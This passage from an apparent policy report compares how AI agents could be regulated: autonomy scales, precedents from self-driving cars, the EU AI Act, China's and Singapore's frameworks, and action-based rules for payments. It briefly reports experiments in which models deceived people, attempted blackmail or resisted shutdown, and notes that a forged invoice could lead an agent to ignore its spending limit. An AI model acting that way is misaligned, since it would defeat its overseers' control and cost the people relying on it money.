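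The same arrangement can also have different levels on different scales, so a statute that said only "Level 3" would mean very little. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), which sets out a scale for company IT modelled on the one for cars, puts a system at Level 2 if it recommends actions from a fixed catalogue and a human decides whether to carry them out. On the Knight First Amendment Institute's scale, a human approver is a mark of Level 4. The same label can also describe either the AI or the user. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out one scale on which "consultant" describes the AI, at Level 2, and another on which it describes the user, at Level 3.

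Researchers have begun to test whether two inspectors would agree on a system's level of autonomy. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025), three researchers read the code of ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents, and scored each as lower, middle or higher on five attributes. Their overall agreement was 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed fairly well on how people stay involved (0.65) but poorly on which actions a system can take (0.30), partly because developers add their own tools. The pilot was small, but agreement of 0.30 is far too low to justify basing a fine on the scores.

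Evaluators can grade a dangerous agent by reading its code, without running it. Human checks are harder to grade this way. For example, AutoGen has a setting that makes an agent "always" seek human input, but the agent may carry on after a delay if its developer has also given it an automatic reply. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click. They suggest that the answer may depend on which actions need approval.

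If an agent gets a new tool or environment after it is tested, the Knight First Amendment Institute proposal would require the developer to renew the agent's certificate. That is sensible where the developer controls the tools, but often the deployer does. A workable certificate would have to list the permitted tools and limits and lapse automatically for anyone who goes beyond them, which would put the duty on the deployer.

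### What happened with self-driving cars

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels in its standard J3016. At Level 0, a person does all the driving. A Level 1 car helps with either steering or speed and a Level 2 car helps with both, but the driver must watch the road at all times. A Level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions and may prompt the person to take over. Engineers call these conditions, such as road type, weather and time of day, the "operational design domain". A Level 4 car needs nobody to take over within its domain, and a Level 5 car can drive wherever a person could. The line between Levels 2 and 3 matters most in law, because there the job of watching the road passes from the person to the car.

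On 14 December 2016 Uber began offering rides in San Francisco in self-driving Volvos, with a person at the wheel to monitor them. It advertised the cars to customers as "Self-Driving Ubers". California required a permit to test autonomous vehicles, and Uber had none. The law defined autonomous technology as able to drive "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". Uber's *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco* argued that its cars could not drive without monitoring and so fell outside the definition. The statement compared them to cars with Tesla's Autopilot, which were on the same roads without a permit, and cited the law's exclusion for driver assistance.

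The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) replied the same day in a letter reproduced in Etopia News' *DMV chief counsel warns Uber about operating self-driving cars* (2016). The DMV argued mainly from the purpose of the permit and did not address Uber's reading of "monitoring". Permits ensured that companies could pay for damage, trained their test drivers, and reported collisions and times when someone had to disengage the technology for safety. Twenty companies had complied. Two days later Neri and Tigno (2016), writing for the state's Attorney General, threatened to seek an injunction. The DMV then revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber trucked its fleet to Arizona, which required no special permit. By March 2017 the company was preparing to apply for a California permit, according to Fortune's *Uber Wants a Permit to Restart Its Self-Driving Car Pilot in California* (2017).

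Uber backed down before any court ruled, but its argument was better than the outcome suggests. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who had followed the drafting, said a lawyer could argue that Uber was reading the letter of the law correctly. He remembered discussing the same argument in 2012, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Uber self-driving cars hit the streets of San Francisco*. The permit rule was circular because a company had to agree that a human driver could take control to get a permit, but if the human's presence took the car out of the definition, the company needed no permit.

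California fixed the definition in stages. The California DMV (2018) deleted the disputed phrase and defined a test vehicle as one that performs the driving task but needs continuous supervision by a person. In 2024, the California Legislature's *AB1777* added SAE levels to the statutory definition. Under the rules adopted in April 2026 in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a person monitoring the car "shall not affect" whether it is an autonomous test vehicle. The rules also cover vehicles "capable or designed with the goal" of operating at Level 3 or above, so a prototype that still needs constant watching can count. To decide whether a vehicle qualifies, officials may use any relevant information, including demonstrations, other agencies' reports and the news.

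These rules are less precise so that they are hard to evade. They also cover later changes to a system. Under the California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), a company testing driverless cars must apply to modify its permit if it changes the SAE level, adds a type of road or a new area, or raises the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. A similar list for agents might include adding a new tool, raising a spending limit and removing an approval step.

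A cut-off at Level 3 excludes Level 2 cars, however well they drive and however little their drivers watch. California's later dispute with Tesla was about this kind of driver assistance, and the state had to use a different law. In December 2025 the California DMV found that the terms "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading marketing (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Avoids California Sales Halt Over Autopilot Marketing* (2026) reports that Tesla, which had already made clear that "Full Self-Driving" needs a supervising driver, stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and avoided a 30-day suspension of its sales licence. The remedy changed Tesla's marketing but did not require a testing permit for the cars.

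### Britain's authorisation by conditions and roles

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 relies less on levels of autonomy and assigns responsibility by role. A vehicle needs authorisation before it may drive itself on British roads, and the authorisation covers stated places and circumstances. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat, called the "user-in-charge", is not criminally liable for the way it drives, and the company behind the technology is answerable instead. The user becomes responsible again after being asked, with enough warning, to take over. Under a 2018 act, the insurer compensates a victim first and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault.

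Interface presents the British system as one of autonomy levels, but it describes a single threshold, at which a vehicle can drive itself, combined with an official approval. The more useful difference from California is in the incentives. Uber gained by arguing that its cars fell outside California's definition. A British manufacturer that said a person must monitor the car at all times would leave that person liable and could not sell the car as self-driving. The manufacturer therefore has a reason to apply for approval, much as businesses have a reason to want E-SIGN's definition of an electronic agent to cover them.

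It was not yet known how well this worked when Interface wrote in April 2025, because no such cars were in use on British roads. Nevada approves autonomous vehicles subject to conditions. In August 2026, its transport authority allowed Tesla to carry paying passengers in up to 5,000 fully autonomous vehicles in one county during the first year, and Waymo and Aviari to do so in up to 1,000 each, according to the Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026). Service to the airport needs separate permission.

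No comparable authority approves AI agents, and one that did would have a harder job, because driving is a single task and people broadly agree on what bad driving looks like. An authority could approve an agent for "paying invoices of up to €10,000 from listed suppliers" but hardly for "office work".

### Is it worth measuring?

The strongest reason to measure autonomy is that regulators can then require precautions before an agent causes harm, just as a permit can require insurance and trained drivers before a car is driven on public roads. Boddy and Joseph cite experiments in which models deceived people, attempted blackmail or resisted being shut down, and it is better to discover those tendencies before a serious incident. Action-based rules can also require precautions in advance, but only for actions that a legislature thought to list, and some harms come from sequences of steps that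 each look harmless.

Any cut-off gives developers a reason to build agents that fall below it. Interface counts this as a benefit, because if Level 5 agents face a higher standard of care, developers may prefer Level 3 or 4 agents that need user approval for financial transactions. This is right whenever the feature that lowers the level also lowers the risk. A spending limit does so almost by definition. An approval button may not, and adding one costs less than employing someone to review requests attentively. The Knight First Amendment Institute paper acknowledges that a Level 4 agent that can earn revenue after one simple approval has similar risks to a Level 5 agent that needs no approval.

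Measures of autonomy seem worth developing for dangers that lie in the model itself, such as resistance to shutdown, because any rule that lists actions will miss some. For false invoices, measuring autonomy is an indirect way to find out whether anyone checks the supplier.

### A level-based rule and the four builds

Suppose a law required an independent safety test for any system above a cut-off. The legislature could base the cut-off on the user's role and set it at Level 4 of the five levels. It could instead use an agency score from Boddy and Joseph's probes and set the cut-off below the score of the model in build A. Or it could follow California's approach to cars and cover software that can carry out a whole task, such as processing an invoice from receipt to payment, whether or not a person monitors it.

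| Cut-off | Build A: model in a loop | Build B: fixed program | Build C: chain of narrow programs | Build D: loop with approval clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's role | Covered | Probably covered | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Agency score | Covered | Doubtful | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Whole task | Covered | Covered | Doubtful | Covered |

Rules based on levels of autonomy handle build B better than SB 1106 does. Build B plans nothing, but it runs without its user, which is what the Knight First Amendment Institute's scale measures. The utility could reply that the scale describes Level 5 agents as making their own plans. Build B would face lighter rules under other scales. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), suggest that agents which only execute predefined workflows may need minimal oversight. Build B's agency score depends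 on what the regulator tests. The model might score high on general scenarios and low when all it does is copy an account number from an invoice.

In build C, each program acts only when the previous one calls it, so each looks like a Level 1 tool, and some may contain no language model to probe. The whole-task version would cover this chain only if the law let a regulator assess several firms' products as one system. That version is the most durable of the three, but it is much too broad because it would also cover harmless automation, such as the automatic payroll that companies have run for decades. Rules for self-driving cars avoid this problem because there were no earlier, harmless driverless cars for them to cover by mistake.

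Build D resembles Uber's car, with a clerk in the driver's role. The clerk is an approver, which makes the system Level 4. But the same scale also says that an agent that must consult its user before each action has a low level of autonomy, and the utility would certainly cite that passage. Builds A and D would probably get the same agency score because the clerk's click happens outside the model, so having a careful reviewer would not improve the utility's score. The whole-task version also ignores the clerk.

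None of these cut-offs separates a careful clerk from a careless one. A regulator could tell them apart by mixing false invoices with real ones and counting how many the clerk stops. But the result would hold only for that clerk and that workload. The provider could not obtain it before selling the system, and the utility would have to repeat the test whenever the staff changed or the number of invoices grew.

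## Broad definitions combined with lists of uses: the EU, China and Singapore

The EU's AI Act covers agents without defining them or measuring their autonomy. It defines "AI system" so broadly that nearly every agent fits, and reserves its heavier duties for systems whose providers intend them for certain listed uses, such as ranking job applicants or judging whether a person can repay a loan. A company that sells an agent in the EU therefore has to work out what the agent is for, but can mostly ignore whether it counts as an agent. China and Singapore also expect more of agents in riskier settings, but both address agents as a category, and neither has attached penalties to that category.

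### How the AI Act covers agents

Article 3(1) of the act defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. The system "may" adapt after deployment but doesn't have to, and the phrase "varying levels" means the definition needs no scale of autonomy. The inference requirement excludes ordinary software, such as a spreadsheet that adds up invoices by a formula. A language model meets the requirement because it has to work out its output from the text it receives.

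Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, compare this definition with the usual features of an agent and find that an agent satisfies every element. They think legislators deliberately left out the word "agent" so that they would not have to revise the act whenever architectures changed. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* similarly says that agents are not a separate category and that the definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are "sufficient to cover AI agents". The Commission adds that its thinking about agents is "only preliminary".

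Meeting the act's definition of an AI system triggers few duties by itself. The act bans a handful of practices, including harmful manipulation, and Article 50 requires some systems to disclose that they are AI. Most of the other duties for AI systems apply only to "high-risk" ones. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as a medical device, or because its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep logs, make human oversight possible and meet requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

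Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. It lists only particular uses within each area. For example, it includes assessing a person's creditworthiness but not a company's.

The act regulates the model inside an agent separately. A general-purpose model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform many different tasks, which describes the language models in most agents. The strictest duties fall on providers of models with "systemic risk". These include models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and any others that the Commission designates. According to the Commission, a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when it designates models. An agent built on another firm's model therefore has two regulated parts, often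 with two providers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand access to the most advanced models. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before then (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

The rules on high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for regulated products, but standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies needed. In 2026 the Council and the Parliament postponed both dates in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The provider of an agent that ranks job applicants therefore does not have to meet the act's high-risk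 requirements until December 2027. The act's first bans have applied since February 2025 and its duties on general-purpose models since August 2025.

The original act also exempted high-risk systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026, unless their design later changed significantly or a public authority used them. Rebuilding a recruitment product from a fixed program into an agent that plans could bring it under the rules, even if it still ranked the same applicants in the same order. Architecture can therefore affect when the duties start, although the list of uses does not refer to it.

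### A purpose fixed before the sale

Whether a system falls under the listed uses depends on its "intended purpose", meaning the use described in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider has to decide before the sale whether that purpose is on the list. The main difference from an action-based rule is that software sold for ranking job applicants is high-risk before it has ranked anyone, so a regulator can require precautions before anyone loses a job offer.

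The drawback of acting early is that the provider has to predict how customers will use the system. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the act tacitly relies on three assumptions: that a system has clear bounds when it enters use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that providers and deployers have distinct roles. They think these assumptions may work for conventional AI but become "brittle" for agents. An agent's uses depend on the tools and permissions it gets after it leaves the provider, whereas a credit-scoring program's uses are more or less settled by then.

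Suppose a provider sells the water utility an agent for routine office work, with access to email and calendars. A personnel manager then gives it access to a folder of job applications and asks it to choose ten people to interview. The model and the control program have not changed, and the provider may know nothing about the folder, but the agent is now doing something on the list.

Under Article 25 of the act, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. In the example, the utility would have to manage and document the risks of a system it did not build, which relies on a model it cannot inspect. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents worsen the existing gaps in knowledge between model providers, system providers and deployers. The law assigns responsibility, but possibly to the party least able to do the work. The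 personnel manager may also not know that sharing a folder has legal consequences.

An agent's risks can change even when its purpose stays the same. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. The first version lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. A later version, with a second agent as "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the Wall Street Journal it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The purpose was the same in both offices, and the difference lay largely in the people the agent dealt with. Running a shop is not listed in Annex III either, so the high-risk rules would not have required a test. Nor would they require one for a warehouse with millions of euros in sales.

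The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make it harder for providers to leave a system's purpose vague. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft treats those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, especially if they are feasible and foreseeable given what the system can do. A provider cannot exclude a high-risk use with a sentence in the terms of service if its advertising promotes that use.

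This would stop a provider from selling a "general assistant" with a recruitment demonstration on its website and then denying that it was for recruitment. It could also cover far too much, because providers commonly advertise agents as able to do almost anything. On a strict reading, a calendar assistant with careless marketing could become high-risk. A provider could respond by rewriting its brochures and blocking the listed uses in the software. Only blocking those uses reduces the risk, but the draft mainly calls for clear and consistent descriptions and does not clearly require blocking.

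The European Commission invited comments on its draft guidelines until 23 July 2026 on the accompanying page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The guidelines will not be binding even once the Commission adopts them, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the AI Act.

### Approval clicks, split systems and narrow tasks

The draft is more useful on changes of architecture. It states that human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system's purpose is on the list, so a recruitment agent's purpose is still listed even if a person approves each of its choices. The act requires high-risk systems to allow for human oversight, and it would make little sense for that oversight to exempt a system from the requirement. This avoids a problem with SB 1106 and the autonomy scales, under which a person's click could change a system's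 status.

Under the European Commission's draft, a developer also cannot avoid high-risk classification by dividing a system into parts. If several AI systems together materially influence a decision about an individual, the draft assesses them as one. The same applies to "agentic AI systems that coordinate and interact through linked actions" if those actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

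Some systems on the list can still qualify for an exemption under Article 6(3). A provider can claim it if the system does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detects patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing those decisions unless a person properly reviews the matter;
- prepares for an assessment without materially influencing its outcome.

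An AI system that sorts scanned visa documents into fixed folders such as "travel itinerary" could qualify for the exemption. It would not qualify if it also labelled documents "useful" or "less useful", because the label could influence the official's decision. A system that profiles people can never qualify. The provider decides whether the exemption applies, subject to later supervision. The EU therefore has some of the same problem as New York's hiring law, under which employers decide for themselves whether they have a duty.

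The provider can use human involvement as evidence that a task is narrow or preparatory, but adding a reviewer is not enough to obtain the exemption. This is about as well as a written rule can handle perfunctory human approval, because the exemption depends on what the software still decides, which an inattentive reviewer does not change.

One sentence in the draft weakens this approach by withdrawing the exemption from any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems". Under a literal reading, a module that only sorts visa documents could be exempt inside a fixed program but high-risk inside an agentic system. The Commission probably means to cover only arrangements that influence a decision, since another paragraph keeps the exemption for functions that are genuinely separate. But as written, the sentence makes the exemption depend partly on whether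 a system is "agentic", a term that neither the act nor the draft defines.

### Listing what an agent does

Nannini and colleagues advise providers to spend their time on an agent's actions, and not on classifying its architecture. They argue that most agents share the same basic design, a language model that calls tools, so the design says little about which laws apply. Legal status depends instead on three variables: the domain in which the agent works, the type of external action it performs and the people whose rights it affects. Their main table applies this reasoning to nine kinds of agent. Six of them, in shortened form, are:

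| Kind of agent | Typical actions | Main EU rules involved |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Looks up orders, answers questions, gives refunds | Transparency and data protection; high-risk if part of credit or insurance decisions |
| Recruitment | Screens and ranks CVs, schedules interviews, drafts rejections | High-risk under Annex III; data protection rules on automated decisions |
| Coding | Writes, tests and deploys code | Transparency; the Cyber Resilience Act if the code goes into connected products |
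| Finance | Reads invoices, compares them with orders, triggers payments | Data protection; high-risk if it judges creditworthiness; investment law if it gives investment advice |
| Sales and marketing | Writes to prospects, publishes posts, manages advertising | Transparency, data protection and privacy in electronic communications; the Digital Services Act if it publishes on platforms |
| Research | Searches the web and databases, writes summaries | Transparency and copyright; the Data Act if it uses data from connected products |

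The finance row closely matches the utility's invoice system. That agent might pay millions of euros a year without being high-risk. But if someone asked it whether a customer could afford to pay in instalments, the answer might depend on a credit judgement and bring in the full set of high-risk duties. The type of action and the person it affects would be different, even if the model and tools were the same.

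The table also shows that much of the regulation of agents lies outside the AI Act. Many of these laws depend on what happens to data, a product or a customer, so they apply whether or not the software is classed as an agent. A provider that checked only whether its system was high-risk would miss most of them.

Nannini and colleagues therefore tell providers to begin with a full inventory of what the agent does in the outside world, which data pass through it, which systems it connects to and whom it affects. This is good advice for an agent with six fixed tools, but it is much harder to follow for one that controls a web browser or can write and run its own code, since that agent can do nearly everything that websites and computers allow. Its provider can complete the inventory only by first restricting what the agent can do, which may be the best reason to ask for one. The inventory will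 also go out of date when the deployer connects another tool, as in the job applications example, so the deployer needs to keep one as well.

An agent's behaviour can change while it is in use, which is called drift. If the agent saves notes and adjusts its plans, this may happen gradually, without anyone releasing a new version. The act allows a provider to plan for some adaptation in a system's original assessment. A later change outside that plan is a "substantial modification" if it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose, and the system then needs a new assessment. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently satisfy the act's essential requirements.

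This conclusion comes from a reading of the requirements, and no court or regulator has ruled on it. The reasoning is persuasive, because a provider that cannot tell how a system has changed cannot show that the change stayed within the plan. But the conclusion covers only high-risk agents whose drift is untraceable. A developer can log each saved note, keep earlier copies of the agent's memory or turn the memory off. Logs or earlier copies would have revealed the change when the utility's agent saved a note that one supplier's invoices needed no checking. They would reveal much less if the change came from thousands of small notes, none of which had a clear effect on its own.

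### What the technical standards cover

The act states its requirements in general terms. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards with the technical detail at the Commission's request. The standards are voluntary, but once the EU has published a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching part of the act. The main drafts cover quality management, risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, data quality and bias.

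The work is very late. The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Six of the most delayed drafts are on a faster procedure that allows publication directly after a successful public vote. The target is the end of 2026. The quality management standard, which covers how a provider organises its work, came out in October 2026. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the rest were still under development that month.

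Like the act, the drafts do not use "agent" as a legal category, but they have to account for agents. Nannini and colleagues report that the risk management draft requires providers to consider a system's autonomy and adaptiveness when they identify its risks. The cybersecurity draft addresses the attacks that become possible when a model can call tools, and flags open-ended code execution as a risk. The draft also raises the question of where to enforce an agent's permissions, which Nannini and colleagues want done outside the model. If the utility's agent may pay no more than €10,000, the payment program should refuse a larger transfer. An instruction in the prompt is weaker protection, because a forged invoice might cause the model to ignore it.

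The standards may not be good enough. The Future Society, a research organisation where two of the three people who wrote *Regulating AI Agents* work, concluded that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Nannini and colleagues note that some of the most useful research on attacks against agents appeared after the cybersecurity draft was largely written. Gardhouse and colleagues say that accuracy and consistency are poor measures of how well an agent performs a long task, and worry that the industry's role in writing standards could weaken the limits on agents.

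Details about architecture nevertheless fit better in standards than in a trigger, because a duty disappears when its trigger goes out of date. If a standard describes last year's agents, standards bodies can revise it, and a recruitment agent is still high-risk in the meantime.

### China's Implementation Opinions

China starts by defining agents. On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. The full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* defines them as "intelligent systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". The Chinese original, which Sinocism prints beside its English version, also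 joins the five capabilities with "and".

This definition would be easy to avoid if it were used as a legal test. A developer could remove an agent's memory between tasks and argue that the agent lacked one of the five capabilities. But little in the Opinions depends on the definition, and their more interesting parts classify decisions and sectors.

Item 6 calls for clear boundaries between three classes of decision: those reserved for the user, those that need the user's authorisation and those the agent may take alone. The user must have the right to know what the agent decides and the final say over it, and the agent must not exceed its authorisation. The Opinions do not assign any decisions to these classes. Geopolitechs lists questions this leaves open, such as whether an agent may make payments, delete files, email customers, approve loans or control industrial equipment by itself.

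A regulator might require a person to decide whether to cut off a district's water, but let a water utility's agent pay a new supplier with authorisation and file old invoices without it. Such a list would resemble action-based rules, since each entry would name an act and a condition for performing it. But it would apply only to agents, so it would not cover a fixed program that cut off the water unless the regulator extended it to other software.

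Item 11 also distinguishes between sectors. In "sensitive sectors and key industries", the authorities are to decide where companies may use agents, and to apply measures such as filing requirements, testing and product recalls. In lower-risk fields such as entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely on companies' own assessments, reports, platform rules and industry self-regulation. They do not list the sensitive sectors, but another item supports mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security, which gives some indication of which they are. A water utility would be hard to classify, because paying its invoices is office work but its network controls part of an essential service.

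The Opinions do not yet create duties that officials could enforce with fines. They are a policy document, and Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls them guidelines. They set no penalties and no start date for duties, and item 11 refers to other laws and regulations for the measures it describes. Much of the text promotes the use of agents in 19 areas, from factories to courts. According to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, the State Council's legislative plan for 2026 called for faster work on AI legislation, which could give the classes of decision legal force.

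China's separate Interim Measures on humanlike AI are binding, and companies have treated them differently from the Opinions. Chen (2026) reports in *Are we human?* that ByteDance and Alibaba moved to disable customised humanlike agents in their Doubao and Qwen apps before the measures took effect on 15 July 2026. The Opinions have so far led mainly to more guidance. In July 2026, a national standards committee issued a guide to deploying agents securely, which Hong Kong's privacy regulator, the PCPD (2026), used to prepare its own checklist. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes guides in this series as practical advice, not binding regulation. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 followed in September, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

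The Opinions also encouraged companies to write their own rules. On 4 November 2026, a research institute under the industry ministry led 20 organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, in releasing a "self-discipline convention" on agents. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists its eight commitments. These include improving security and user protection, but also deploying agents faster in industry, so the convention is partly a plan for growth.

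### Singapore's two questions

Singapore's media and technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, issued its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. Under the framework, an agent's risk depends partly on what it can access, such as sensitive data or outside systems, and on whether its actions can be undone. The University of Hong Kong's *智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见* (2026) contrasts the framework's "bottom-up" method with China's top-down list of priority sectors.

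The first question deals well with the difficulty of fixing an agent's purpose in advance. When the personnel manager gave the office agent access to the job applications, the agent's reach changed, and the utility could see this in its permission settings without asking what the provider had intended. The utility can also repeat the assessment every time it connects a new tool. In the EU, a provider that assessed the agent before the sale would have had to guess what the agent would be able to reach.

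Whether an action can be undone is harder to judge than it looks, because reversing the action may not undo its consequences. The utility can restore a firewall setting in seconds, but that does not remove an intruder who got in while the setting was wrong. Whether someone can undo the consequences depends partly on how soon anyone notices them. A bank may be able to reverse a fraudulent payment if the utility notices it quickly, but nobody can recall 50,000 text messages after customers have read them.

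Because the framework is voluntary, vague answers about whether an action is reversible do little harm. A company can call a firewall change reversible and still decide to require approval for it. A law that imposed fines would need a threshold. It might, for example, count an action as reversible only if the company can undo its effects within an hour without loss to anyone else.

### The definition, the list and the four builds

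In the EU, the list of uses mostly determines which rules apply to an agent, because nearly all agents meet the definition. The definition still separates AI systems from ordinary software. If a company ranked job applicants with a fixed formula, such as two points for each year of experience, instead of a language model, the ranking program would probably no longer be an AI system, and the high-risk rules would no longer apply, even if the same people got interviews. For Chinese agents, the classes of decision and the sectors would matter more than the definition once binding rules specify them. Singapore relies on its questions about reach and reversibility, and has no fixed list of uses to keep up to date.

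None of the utility's three tasks is clearly on the EU's list. Annex III covers credit checks on individuals, but not payments to suppliers or service messages to customers. The firewall comes closest, because the list includes safety components in the supply of water. But the act's recital 55 states that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components, and a firewall's purpose is to protect a network.

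The results are quite different if the utility also uses the system to choose which job applicants to interview. In build B, the fixed program would call the model to score each application. In build C, one firm's program would extract qualifications, another's would score them and a third's would send invitations.

| Approach | Build A: model in a loop | Build B: fixed program | Build C: chain of narrow programs | Build D: loop with approval clicks |
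|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules, original three tasks | Probably not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| EU high-risk rules, with applicant selection | Covered | Covered | Covered if assessed as one system | Covered |
| China's Opinions | Covered | Doubtful | Doubtful | Covered |
| Singapore's framework | Covered | Doubtful | Doubtful | Covered |

For applicant selection, the EU's approach is more durable than SB 1106 or any of the autonomy scales. Build B is not exempt as a narrow procedural task, because a score is a judgement that influences the decision. Using several suppliers does not exempt build C, though the utility and the three firms may argue over which of them is the provider. The click in build D does not exempt it either. These results rest partly on the Commission's non-binding draft, but they also follow fairly naturally from the wording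 of a rule about what a system is for.

For the original three tasks, the EU also treats the builds alike, because it classes none of them as high-risk. No high-risk duty would apply to the €9,000 payment on a forged invoice, whichever build was used. One possible exception is that the Commission's draft might make build A or D high-risk if its provider advertised it as a general assistant without excluding the listed uses. Build B would escape, because a provider would rarely describe a fixed invoice program so loosely. This difference would come from the advertising and would not help the utility detect a forgery.

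A list of uses can still work when architectures change, but it can miss new uses. The act therefore requires a yearly review of the list, and the Commission can add uses to Annex III without passing a new law. However, Article 7 requires any addition to fall within one of the eight existing areas. Supplier payments don't fit any of them very well, so adding them would probably require the Parliament and the Council to amend the act.

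Builds B and C may again fall outside China's definition and Singapore's focus on agentic AI, because neither plans its own work and build B may keep no memory from one invoice to the next. The answers to Singapore's two questions would be the same for all four builds, since each can reach the same bank account and the payment is equally hard to recover. Under the voluntary framework, a careful utility can ask these questions about its fixed programs too.

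China's three classes of decision would in principle apply equally to builds A and D, but the outcome would depend largely on what counts as authorisation. If a future rule required the user to authorise payments to new suppliers, build D would prompt the user to approve each payment with a click. In build A, the utility could try to satisfy the same rule by giving one general permission on the day it installed the agent.

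## How an action-based rule works

An action-based rule on payments covers a payment whoever or whatever makes it, whereas China's three classes of decision would apply only to agents. To write such a rule, a lawmaker has to name an action surface, set a threshold, choose a gatekeeper, state a duty and decide who is responsible for a breach. None of these steps requires defining an agent, though some raise other problems of definition.

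### The five decisions

An action surface is a place where software's output takes effect in the world, such as a payment network, a control system or a messaging network. A rule that names one defines what counts as an action. "Transfers out of a bank account" works well as a definition because the bank already records the time, amount and recipient of each transfer. Nobody keeps a list of "acts that affect a customer's finances", so a court would have to identify them one by one afterwards.

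The threshold can be a size, a number or a degree of severity. Payments can be measured by size, and a carrier can count messages. Size and number are not much use for firewall changes, because a single wrong setting can do serious damage. A rule about firewalls has to describe severity in words, such as "any change that lets outside computers reach the pumps".

The gatekeeper is the party that can see and stop an action at the surface, such as a bank, a grid operator or a phone carrier. If the threshold is a total, the gatekeeper must also know whose actions to add together. The company that supplies the model often doesn't know this. Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate requests through its public programming interface into one session of work, and it cannot tell whether the financial trades that its model Claude orders go through. The utility's bank knows which transactions belong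 to each account it holds and whether they went through. Some surfaces have no independent gatekeeper. For example, the utility may be the only party that can see a change to its own firewall, so a rule about that change relies on the utility to police itself.

The duty can take several forms, and a rule may combine them:

- Check: compare the action with other information, such as whether the account belongs to the supplier named on the invoice.
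- Delay: hold the action for a set time so that someone can notice a mistake.
- Confirm: ask a person whether the action is right.
- Log: record what happened, when and for whom.
- Report: tell an authority or the people affected.
- Reverse: undo the action if it turns out to be wrong.

Logs make it possible to calculate the total amount sent to fraudsters, but they do not recover the money. If an action cannot be undone, only a check, a delay or a confirmation beforehand can prevent the harm.

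Requiring a person to confirm an agent's actions is the obvious choice, and lawmakers could easily overuse it. Anthropic found that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it approve every action automatically in about 20 percent of sessions. The share passed 40 percent among people with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic concludes that a legal requirement to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that rules should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and step in. This conclusion suits Anthropic, which sells agents, but it is consistent with what is known about people clicking through repeated prompts.

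However, a person needs time to step in. A programmer can test an agent's code before releasing it, but a bank transfer may go through in a second. A delay gives the person that time, and a threshold limits confirmation to the few payments that deserve attention. Stein similarly suggests that developers and regulators could require a human to authenticate consequential actions such as large transfers and legal registrations.

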